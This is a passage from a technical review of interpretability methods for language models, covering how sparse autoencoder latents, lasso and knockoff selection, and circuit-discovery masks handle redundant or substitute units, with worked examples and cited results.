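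Delisle and Tan trace this to massive activations, a few very large values that occur at certain positions in the text. Because of them, a single direction accounts for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied. An autoencoder can reconstruct this direction perfectly with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and cancel in all other directions. There are infinitely many such combinations, so each training run produces a different one.

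The cancellation makes the effects of single ablations look too large. Suppose the signal along the dominant direction has size 1 and two latents each supply half of it. Each latent's squared cosine similarity with that direction is 0.05, so it needs an activation of 2.24 to supply its half. It then also adds 2.18 in a perpendicular direction, which the other latent cancels. Ablating one latent leaves a squared error of 5, because nothing cancels the other's perpendicular part, while ablating both leaves a squared error of only 1. This is the reverse of masking, and it resembles the earlier pair of neurons whose activations always matched and whose difference the network penalised.

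Delisle and Tan tested the explanation by removing only part of each latent's contribution. The table gives the increase in loss for the 50 most important latents in Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Part removed | Sum of 50 single ablations | All 50 ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| Whole contribution | 5.50 | 5.65 |
| Only the part along the dominant direction | 0.28 | 4.43 |
| Only the part in all other directions | 5.07 | 1.98 |

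It is a coincidence that the single effects in the first row add up to nearly the joint effect, as they would under perfect dilution. The other two rows show that the single ablations do damage mainly by breaking the cancellation, while the joint ablation does it mainly by removing the dominant direction. Along that direction the scores are masked, with a joint effect 16 times the sum of the single effects. Masking can occur even if the latents aren't substitutes, because the model may still work with a slightly weaker signal and fail only when most of it is gone.

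Removing the dominant direction before training the autoencoder, and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards, makes the important latents recur across runs. A simpler remedy is to leave the autoencoder unchanged and drop from the ranking the 1 to 4 per cent of latents that point noticeably along the dominant direction. The table shows the percentage of latents with a match in another run.

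| Model | All latents | Top 50 | Top 50, direction removed before training | Top 50, aligned latents excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 73.0 | 77.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 99.5 | 95.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 92.0 |

The two Gemma models, in which the dominant direction accounts for the smallest share of variance, never had the problem. The remedy also doesn't make latents in general more reproducible, since between 44 and 68 per cent of the whole dictionary has a match with or without it.

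A lasso penalty on the activations also works. In GPT-2 it raised the share of the top 50 with a match from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. In the example with two latents, their activations add up to 4.47, while a single latent along the dominant direction needs an activation of only 1, so the penalty is lower for the single latent. But, as with the gauges, the penalty doesn't distinguish one latent from two exact copies of it, so it removes arbitrary combinations of directions but not necessarily duplicates.

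To find lasting latents, Martin-Linares and Ling trained an autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, scored its latents by gradient times activation, and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90 per cent of the total score. They then trained again with that set as a fixed core. After seven rounds, 197 latents had survived the last two selections. Recurrence is weaker evidence here than in separate training runs, because each round copied and froze the weights that determine when the core latents respond.

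Their selection rule is also vulnerable to dilution. Suppose nine independent latents score 10 each and ten near-duplicates score 1 each. The smallest set that reaches 90 per cent of the total score contains only the nine independent latents, although the duplicates together matter as much as any one of them.

### A lasso that draws circuits

Regression can also estimate which units influence which. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, introduce CircuitLasso, which predicts the activations in a later layer from those in an earlier one and treats each nonzero coefficient as a connection. For latents, it minimises

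‖Z_j − AᵀZ_i‖² + λ‖A‖₁.

Z_i holds the latents' activations at an earlier place in the network, and Z_j holds those at a later place. A holds the coefficients, and the second term is the lasso penalty on all the coefficients. A similar regression links the last layer's latents to the label the researcher wants to explain. The method needs only recorded activations, with no gradients or interventions.

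Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 16 small artificial transformers with known circuits and on one task with a circuit from a real model. It averaged 3.16 errors per task, counting both missed and false connections. Edge attribution patching, which applies gradient attribution to connections, averaged 3.61, and a version with integrated gradients averaged 2.98. CircuitLasso took 16 seconds per task, a third of the time the integrated-gradients version took.

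Equal accuracy is less informative here because the artificial circuits are tiny. They average 3.3 connections in the per-case results, of which CircuitLasso missed an average of 1.9 and the integrated-gradient method 1.65. All three methods missed about half the true connections or more. A method that returned no connections would make 3.3 errors on average, compared with 2.3 for CircuitLasso on the same cases. Most of CircuitLasso's errors (81 per cent) were omissions, as one would expect from a penalty that sets coefficients to zero, but so were most of the gradient methods' errors.

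When latents are near-duplicates, the lasso may select either one, and the selection can differ from one regression to the next. If two duplicates in layer 8 both feed ten latents in layer 9, CircuitLasso may link some of the ten to one duplicate and the rest to the other. The duplicates would then appear to have different functions, even though only small differences in the data determined which one was selected each time. If the network uses just one of them, some of the connections may start from the wrong one. Duplicates in the later layer cause less trouble because they are outcomes of separate regressions and don't compete for selection.

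Yin and colleagues report related false connections in GPT-2 small. A latent for words ending in "-self" appeared to depend on a latent for hunger and thirst. They attribute this to the two concepts often occurring in the same sentences. Their method averages each latent's activation over all the words in a sentence, so latents that respond to different words in the same sentence can become correlated. They warn against reading the coefficients as exact causal effects.

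They also used the method to remove gender information from a classifier that predicts professions from biographies, trained on data in which gender and profession were correlated. They ranked latents by their lasso coefficients, manually selected those related to gender, and set them to zero. Before this, gender could be predicted from the classifier's results with 78 to 87 per cent accuracy, depending on the model. Afterwards, accuracy was 50 to 51 per cent, about chance.

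A lasso classifier gives many latents a coefficient of zero, so other gender latents may remain after the ones it uses are removed. Retraining is a stricter test, because a new classifier can rely on duplicates that the first one ignored. After retraining on the same biased data, the accuracy for gender was still only 51 to 53 per cent. If the new classifier could use all the remaining latents, few useful duplicates can have been left. For this task, lasso scores combined with human inspection seem to have found most of the group, though the inspection may have contributed as much as the lasso.

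### Knockoffs and near-duplicates

A lasso with thousands of latents will also select some irrelevant ones by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, artificial copies that show how well an irrelevant latent would do. Swapping any latents with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so each knockoff has the same distribution as its original and the same correlations with all the other latents. The knockoffs are generated without using the labels, so they contain no information about the labels beyond what the real latents provide.

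The method fits a lasso on the originals and the knockoffs together and computes, for each latent,

W = |weight of the original| − |weight of the knockoff|.

For an irrelevant latent, W is as likely to be negative as positive. For any threshold t, the number of latents with W below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant latents have W above t. The method chooses the lowest t for which this number plus one, divided by the number of latents with W of at least t, is at most the target false discovery rate.

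Enkhbayar applied this method to an autoencoder for Pythia-70M and 4,096 film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. He took the 512 latents with the highest average activation, out of 32,768. The method selected 129 of the 512 at a target rate of 10 per cent. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

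Near-duplicates make the second half of that conclusion doubtful. Knockoff theory counts a latent as irrelevant if it adds nothing about the label once all the others are known. Two exact copies therefore both count as irrelevant, however informative they are. Each of the five identical gauges scores zero under conditional permutation for the same reason. Some of the 383 latents that the method rejected may thus be strongly related to sentiment but replaceable by others.

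Near-duplicates also make it harder to select latents that do add something. For latents with variance 1, Enkhbayar's construction sets the correlation between each latent and its knockoff to 1 − s. s can be at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of the latents' covariance matrix, which is close to zero when some latents are nearly combinations of others. Suppose two latents have a correlation of 0.99 and all the others are independent. The smallest eigenvalue is then 0.01 and s is at most 0.02, so each knockoff has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original. The lasso can hardly distinguish them, and W becomes unreliable. Because the construction uses the same s for all 512 latents, one pair of near-duplicates weakens the test for every latent.

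The guarantee on the false discovery rate is also only approximate here, because the knockoffs are drawn from a normal distribution, while latents are zero on many inputs. For example, the latent with the third-highest W was active only 5 per cent of the time.

Testing groups would reduce the loss of power, because the joint distribution would have to stay the same only when all of a group's members are swapped with their knockoffs at once. The knockoffs of two near-duplicates could then be almost independent of the originals, and the test could compare the groups' total lasso weights. Enkhbayar suggests testing groups first and then refining the selection within them. The first step would detect that a group matters, but the second would again have to distinguish between near-duplicates.

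### Building groups into the dictionary or finding them afterwards

Martin-Linares and Ling built on Matryoshka autoencoders, which already give the dictionary some group structure. A Matryoshka autoencoder trains several nested dictionaries at once, and each must reconstruct the activations on its own. The smallest dictionary has to cover broad concepts, while the larger ones add detail. Martin-Linares and Ling say this greatly reduces splitting and absorption but leaves some redundant latents.

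A group-lasso penalty on the activations favours equal division within a group, so it would keep two identical latents active instead of merging them. A researcher would then know which latents belong together, but in an additive network each would receive only half the importance.

Latents can also be grouped after training. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, describe each latent by the contexts in which it is most active and measure how far one latent's contexts would have to move to match another's. They cluster the latents of a circuit by this distance. Unlike a comparison of directions, this distance also works for latents in different layers.

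To test the clusters, Cao and colleagues gave a language model half of a cluster's latents and asked it to describe what those latents had in common. The model then had to pick out the other half from a mixture that included latents from other clusters. With circuits of 200 latents in 20 clusters, it was right 64 per cent of the time for Gemma-2-2B and 74 per cent for GPT-2. When the clusters were based on the cosine similarity of directions, it was right 55 and 72 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues also looked for latents that repeatedly fall into the same cluster in circuits for similar tasks. For continuing a number sequence, they found one group that detects opening brackets and another that recognises repeated patterns.

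A shared description isn't evidence of a shared causal role, and latents in the same cluster can be related in different ways. In Yin and colleagues' circuits, latents for "-self" appear in every layer from 8 to 12. These may be successive stages of one signal, in which case ablating an early one would also suppress the later ones. Two such latents in the same layer could instead be substitutes. Ablating the latents separately and together would distinguish these cases.

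The clusters could supply the predefined groups that a group lasso needs. But Cao and colleagues cluster only latents already in a circuit, and they build circuits by selecting latents with gradient attribution, so masked latents never become candidates.

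## Learned masks and group penalties inside a network

Scoring units one at a time misses an important group if each of its members scores zero alone. Mask learning selects a set of units together, so whether it keeps one unit depends on which others it keeps. Researchers call such a set, together with the connections between its units, a circuit.

### How mask learning works

Every unit gets a mask value m between 0 and 1. During the search, its activation is

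m × clean activation + (1 − m) × corrupted activation.

As in patching, the corrupted activation comes from a similar prompt with a different answer. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, a mask value of 0.25 gives it an activation of 1.5. Gradient descent adjusts all the mask values together while the network's weights stay fixed. The training objective penalizes differences from the original model's output, and it also penalizes each unit whose mask value isn't zero.

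The number of nonzero mask values changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, avoid this problem by drawing the mask values at random. Each unit has one trainable parameter that makes high or low draws more likely. The method stretches the draws to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then clips them at 0 and 1 so that exact zeros and ones are common. At the parameter's neutral setting, 17 per cent of draws are exactly 0 and 17 per cent are exactly 1. The penalty for each unit is the probability that its draw isn't 0, which changes smoothly with the parameter. After training, the method keeps the units for which this probability is above one half.

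On the task of completing prompts like "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", this removed 76 per cent of GPT-2 small's attention heads and more than half of its neurons. The remaining circuit still ranked the right name above the wrong one on 96 per cent of the prompts.

Other methods mask connections (edges), as in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024). *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) allows only mask values of 0 and 1 and penalises the number of ones. Its learned masks gave much smaller circuits than selecting the units with the highest gradient attributions. But a search that drops units that could replace the ones it keeps will also produce small circuits, so a circuit's small size is no evidence that it contains every member of a group.

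### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyse which edges such searches miss. They divide a circuit into AND, OR and ADDER gates, each with several edges leading into one receiving unit. These gates correspond to the all-required, either-or and additive outputs in the earlier examples.

As in those examples, noising finds every edge of AND and ADDER gates, and denoising finds every edge of OR and ADDER gates.

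How many OR edges a noising method finds depends on how it searches. Chen, Yang and colleagues compare three methods:

- ACDC goes through the edges one by one and permanently removes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. It removes the first edge of a two-input OR gate because the second still works. The second edge then has a large effect, so it stays. The order of the search determines which one survives.
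- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates every edge's effect while all the others are intact, so it finds neither.
- Edge Pruning learns a mask. The output needs one of the two edges, and the penalty removes the other. The initial mask values determine which one it keeps.

All three behaved this way in a one-layer transformer with two attention heads that each output 1. A final function of the sum of their outputs, x, made the heads act as an AND gate, max(0, x − 1), or an OR gate, 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

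A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour alone, and complete if removing it from the network destroys the behaviour. Chen, Yang and colleagues prove that the smallest faithful circuit and the smallest complete one differ:

| | AND gate | OR gate | ADDER gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest faithful circuit | All edges | Any one edge | All edges |
| Smallest complete circuit | Any one edge | All edges | All edges |

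A second OR edge makes the circuit larger without bringing its output any closer to the model's, so it doesn't improve faithfulness. Completeness requires the search to remove every OR edge from the network, because any remaining edge keeps the gate working.

The single OR edge kept in a faithful circuit corresponds to the one variable the lasso keeps from a correlated group. Both methods search for the smallest set that reproduces an output, and neither objective distinguishes between equivalent members of a group, so each method detects the group but omits most of its members.

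### Three search methods on GPT-2 small

Chen, Yang and colleagues combined noising with denoising to recover all three kinds of gate. With this combination, ACDC adds up an edge's effects under both interventions, and EAP adds up its gradient estimates. For Edge Pruning, they trained a separate mask with each intervention and averaged the two, because training on both objectives together could make their gradients interfere.

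The tests used GPT-2 small on three tasks: naming the recipient of a drink, choosing a later year for the end of a war, and matching "themselves" or "herself" to its subject. The circuits ranged from 100 to 5,000 edges. At equal size, removing a circuit found by combining noising and denoising damaged performance more than removing one found by noising alone. The difference was largest for EAP, which misses all the edges of an OR gate. Adding denoising hardly changed faithfulness for ACDC and Edge Pruning, as the theory predicts, because one edge of an OR gate is already enough.

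If a search picks OR edges arbitrarily, repeated runs should disagree. Chen, Yang and colleagues used different random seeds to produce 30 circuits with each method, then counted the edges that appeared in only one circuit of a pair. The table shows how much larger this count was, on average, under noising alone than under the combined method for the task with the drink.

| Edges in each circuit | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
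|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

Two Edge Pruning circuits of 1,000 edges thus differed in about 90 more edges under noising alone, so each had about 45 more edges that the other lacked. Chen, Yang and colleagues attribute the growth of this excess with circuit size to the larger number of OR gates, but as a share of circuit size, the excess hardly grows for Edge Pruning and shrinks for ACDC.

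Averaging probably explains part of the improvement for Edge Pruning. The mean of two separately trained masks varies less than either mask does, even if neither contains an OR gate. Averaging two noising masks would have been a useful control. ACDC doesn't average separate runs, so its smaller reduction in variation is cleaner evidence. EAP's low variation doesn't show that it is complete, because a method that misses every OR edge also won't vary in which ones it selects.

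Chen, Yang and colleagues classed edges found only by noising as AND edges, those found only by denoising as OR edges, and those found by both as ADDER edges. Removing one OR edge had little effect on the output. Removing two ADDER edges had a much larger effect than removing one, whereas removing a second AND edge added little. They measured these effects by KL divergence, in which two small additive effects together count about four times as much as one, so the test can't sharply separate weak substitution from addition. The classes also depend on the noising and denoising circuits being similar in size. If the noising circuit is much larger, many ADDER edges are classed as AND edges.

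The OR edges in the ACDC circuit nearly always came from heads with the same known function, such as several heads that reduce the name movers' attention to the wrong name. AND edges usually came from heads with different functions. This fits the idea that OR inputs are interchangeable, and suggests that knowing units' functions could help in choosing groups.

### Requiring the rest of the network to fail

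DiscoGP, from *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), trains a mask for completeness directly by adding a third term to the objective. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes the three aims: the circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour, the rest of the network should perform little better than chance, and the circuit should be small.

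This needs no predefined groups for three substitutes that act directly on the output. If the circuit contains only one of them, the other two still produce the answer, so the third term pushes them into the circuit too.

A circuit can meet the requirement without including every substitute when the substitutes act through a later unit. Suppose a, b and c all feed d, and d produces the answer. A circuit of a and d works alone. Without it, b and c cannot reach the output, so the rest of the network fails. This circuit is faithful, complete and small, but it contains only one of the three substitutes. The proof by Chen, Yang and colleagues avoids the problem by assuming that each gate's receiving unit connects directly to the output.

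*Interpretability in the Wild* closes the loophole with a stricter definition of completeness, which requires that removing any subset of the circuit have the same effect in the circuit as in the full model. The circuit of a and d fails this test because it stops working when a is removed, while the full model still works through b and c. The drawback is the large number of subsets to test. Denoising with edge masks also closes the loophole, because d recomputes its value from its inputs. As long as one substitute still delivers its clean value, d produces the clean answer.

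Large groups are also hard to find by gradient descent, because the gradient is zero while all the substitutes are present. Random mask values help only when they remove the whole group at once. If each unit is absent from half the draws, a group of three substitutes is entirely absent in one draw out of 8, and a group of ten in one out of 1,024.

The same applies to masks that mark units for removal. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) looks for attention heads whose removal helps a model resist a misleading word in the prompt. It penalises the sum of the mask values and selects the 80 heads with the highest scores. If several heads can each pass on the misleading word, the search has to remove all of them, but a fixed cut-off can leave some out.

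### Different circuits for the same task

Repeated DiscoGP runs can find largely different circuits, which shouldn't happen if the completeness term made masks include every substitute. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit and obtained two circuits for the drink task in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both gave the right name every time, and removing either one left the rest of the network with about 46 per cent accuracy on a choice between two names. The circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the edges found in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges.

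Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that many distinct mechanisms can support one task. But the two circuits aren't substitutes in the sense used here, because the network fails when the first is removed, even though 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges remain. Either the second circuit needs the edges it shares with the first, or the thousands of other remaining edges interfere with it.

The circuits also have more of a common core than their small overlap suggests. Twenty circuits found with the overlap penalty had 11 edges in common, where chance would give none, and these 11 alone achieved over 90 per cent accuracy. Three of them form a path from the input through the first layer's neurons to head 7 in layer 10 and then to the output, and this path achieved 86.7 per cent. When Chen, Jin and colleagues prohibited these three edges, the search found no good circuit for the mixed task, but it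 still found good ones when they separated the prompts by the order of the names.

The three-edge path probably isn't how the model normally solves the task. Head 7 in layer 10 is one of the negative heads described earlier. In this circuit, nothing reaches the inputs that control where the head attends, so it attends equally to every word. If it still suppresses names, it should lower the score for "John", which occurs twice, more than the score for "Mary", which occurs once. That would usually give the right answer without the heads that copy "Mary" in the intact model.

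DiscoGP sets everything outside the circuit to zero, which makes such shortcuts more likely. Haider and colleagues warn that pruning with zeros may find a new solution instead of the model's own, so they use corrupted activations. Their circuits in a Llama model with a billion parameters were highly consistent across five seeds. But corrupted activations don't fully remove the problem, and *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* cautions that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the full model's computation.

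How much circuits overlap also depends on the output they are trained to match. When Chen, Jin and colleagues trained Edge Pruning to match the model's probabilities for all words, circuits from different seeds had 226 edges in common, out of about 500 each. When they trained it only to answer correctly, 35 edges were common to all the circuits, out of about 320 each. Some of the disagreement between circuits may therefore come from training them to reproduce very little of the model's behaviour.

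*Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains a small set of added weights along with the mask, changing the model so that the behaviour moves into fewer edges. This could make substitutes unnecessary, but it wouldn't identify the substitutes in the original model.

### A group penalty on three substitutes

The group lasso kept all five rain gauges, so a group penalty on mask values might keep all the substitutes. Suppose three units have mask values m₁, m₂ and m₃, and the output is min(1, m₁ + m₂ + m₃). The plain penalty is the sum of the mask values. The group penalty is

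√3 × √(m₁² + m₂² + m₃²).

All the masks in the table give the full output of 1.

| Mask values | Plain penalty | Group penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1 | 1.22 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2.45 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |

With the plain penalty, the first three masks are equally good, so the search may return any of them. The group penalty has a single minimum, where the values are equal, so the search would identify all three units.

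This advantage disappears if each unit must be either on or off. Only the first row and the last two are then possible, and the group penalty is lowest for a single unit. Random on/off values also break the tie under the plain penalty. If each of the three units is on in a third of the draws, independently of the others, all three are off in 30 per cent of them. Always keeping one unit on gives a better output for the same expected number of units on.

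Rounding the mask values after training can be even worse. A cut-off of one half turns three values of 1/3 into 0 and removes the whole group. Ranking units by mask value would bring back dilution, as ranking the gauges by coefficient did, so the analyst has to keep every unit with a nonzero value.

The result also depends on how the network responds to partial activations. Suppose the output is the largest of the three mask values instead of min(1, m₁ + m₂ + m₃). The two outputs are identical when every unit is fully on or off, so ablating whole units cannot distinguish them. But three mask values of 1/3 now give an output of only 1/3. Full output requires at least one unit to be fully on, and the mask that achieves this with the smallest group penalty is again 1, 0, 0. Training may not have made the network respond sensibly to a mixture of one third clean and two thirds corrupted activation,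 because such a mixture may never occur in normal use.

Incorrect grouping causes the same errors here as it did with the gauges. The search may drop a substitute that is grouped apart from the others, and may keep an irrelevant unit that is grouped with them.

Instead, the whole group can share a single mask value. This keeps all three substitutes even when mask values are only on or off, but it also keeps any irrelevant unit in the group. A penalty only on the number of groups in use, which ControlBurn's software supports, does not favor keeping every member of a group.

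No published experiment appears to test whether a group penalty over sets of units in a trained network recovers known substitutes. The closest method, from Haider and colleagues, learns mask values for whole blocks of a layer as well as for single heads and neurons. Masking out a block removes everything inside it, but each neuron in a block that is kept still has its own mask value and its own penalty, so the method can still keep one of three substitutes and drop the others. The small transformer with a built-in OR gate would be an easy place to start a direct test, because its substitutes are known.

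### Group penalties on weights

Several papers use the group lasso in neural networks, but their groups are usually the weights of one unit. *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks* (Scardapane, Comminiello and colleagues, 2016) puts all of a neuron's outgoing weights into one group. An ordinary lasso can set many weights to zero and still leave every neuron with a few connections. The group penalty sets all of a neuron's outgoing weights to zero together, so that the neuron can be deleted. The same penalty on an input's weights removes the input. Scardapane and colleagues applied the group penalty during training to make the network smaller, and got the best results when they added an ordinary lasso penalty.

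Across neurons, this penalty works like a lasso. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and their outgoing weights are the vectors w₁ and w₂. The next layer depends only on w₁ + w₂. If both vectors point in the same direction, moving all the weight to one neuron leaves the sum of their lengths unchanged, so the penalty on these two groups stays the same. Deleting the other neuron also shortens the weight vectors of the neurons that feed it, which lowers the total penalty. Training therefore tends to keep only one of the two.

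Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, treat each input's first-layer weights as one group. They fit the network once, then fit it again with a heavier penalty on inputs whose weights were small the first time. For networks with one hidden layer, they prove that with enough data this selects exactly the relevant inputs. The proof assumes that no two hidden units in the true network are identical, and that the inputs can take any combination of values within their range. The second assumption excludes the case that matters here, where inputs are exact copies of each other, such as five identical gauges.

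*LassoNet* (Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues, 2019) also selects inputs. Each input connects directly to the output through a lasso-penalized weight, and can influence the hidden layer only if that weight isn't zero. Lemhadri and colleagues intend the method to keep a single representative of redundant inputs and discard the rest. The lasso in Yin and colleagues' CircuitLasso does select among internal units, but it has no group penalty either.

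### Where the groups could come from

A group penalty over units would need groups that contain the substitutes and little else. Grouping by layer is simplest, but it would put many substitutes in different groups. For example, the six neurons that affect the word after "an" are in six different layers. A layer also contains thousands of neurons with unrelated functions.

Another option is to group units that have high attribution scores on the same prompts, as Shilov and colleagues did for their neuron communities. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how consistently such scores select the same units. They selected the 10 per cent of units with the highest scores on each of 1,000 examples of a task, then calculated the share of each selection that was also selected in at least half the examples. The median share was 88.6 per cent for whole attention heads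 and blocks of neurons, but only 3.9 per cent for single neurons.

The figure may be low because of vote splitting among interchangeable neurons, in which case counting pairs, as Shilov and colleagues did, could recover the group. But the examples may actually depend on different neurons. Heads and blocks are more stable, but they aren't necessarily better candidates, because removing another task's circuit at that level did almost as much damage as removing the task's own.

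The choice of attribution method also changes the groups. Li and Subramani compared two gradient-based methods and found that the neuron circuits the methods produced for the same task shared only 16 per cent of their combined members. Neither method would include a fully masked unit.

Co-activation doesn't depend on a unit's effect on the output, so a group of co-active units can include masked ones. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) measured how sharply each head focused its attention across 2,000 texts. The method uses the state of all the other heads to predict whether each head is more focused than usual, then clusters heads that predict one another. In each experiment, Xu ablated one cluster and compared the effect with that of ablating five random sets of the same size.

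In the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo, ablating a cluster of ten heads lowered accuracy on ordinary text from 27.8 to 10.4 per cent and raised the loss by 1.44, while ablating the random sets slightly lowered the loss. A cluster in Pythia 1B also passed the test. In OLMoE, a model that sends each word through a few of many specialised subnetworks, the first attempt found no meaningful clusters. Xu then grouped the texts by which subnetworks they used and found a cluster of 22 heads that was unlikely to be due to chance. Ablating it lowered the loss by 0.65 on the texts it came from and by 1.25 on the other texts.

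Heads can therefore be active together without supporting the same behaviour, for example because they respond to the same input. Xu ablated only whole clusters, so even the successful tests don't show whether the heads in a cluster can substitute for each other or have additive effects. Grouping heads by co-activation would also miss a backup that is inactive until the main unit fails.

Grouping units by the direction in which they write, as Feucht and colleagues did for addition, could include inactive backups and units that write the same answer for different reasons. The group may also contain units that write along the same line with opposite signs, so the grouping has to take sign into account.

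Group testing can work without meaningful groups or a penalty. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) ablate a large set of the values that blocks of neurons pass to the rest of the network. If enough answers change, they split the set in half and test each half, and so on down to single values. Across their tasks, this method found 97 per cent of the values with the largest individual effects, using about 2 per cent of the computation needed to test every value separately. In arithmetic, ablating all the values it found eliminated at least 97.6 per cent of the model's correct answers.

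The search works because a strong unit's effect usually still shows when a larger set containing it is ablated, even though it may hide the effects of weaker units in that set. Sovrano and colleagues justify the search with a model in which, whenever ablating a set changes an answer, ablating some single member would change it too. Complete substitutes violate this assumption. Suppose a and b are substitutes in a set of four. Ablating all four changes the answer, but if the next split puts a in one half and b in the other, ablating either half alone does not. The search then stops, having detected the group but identified neither member.
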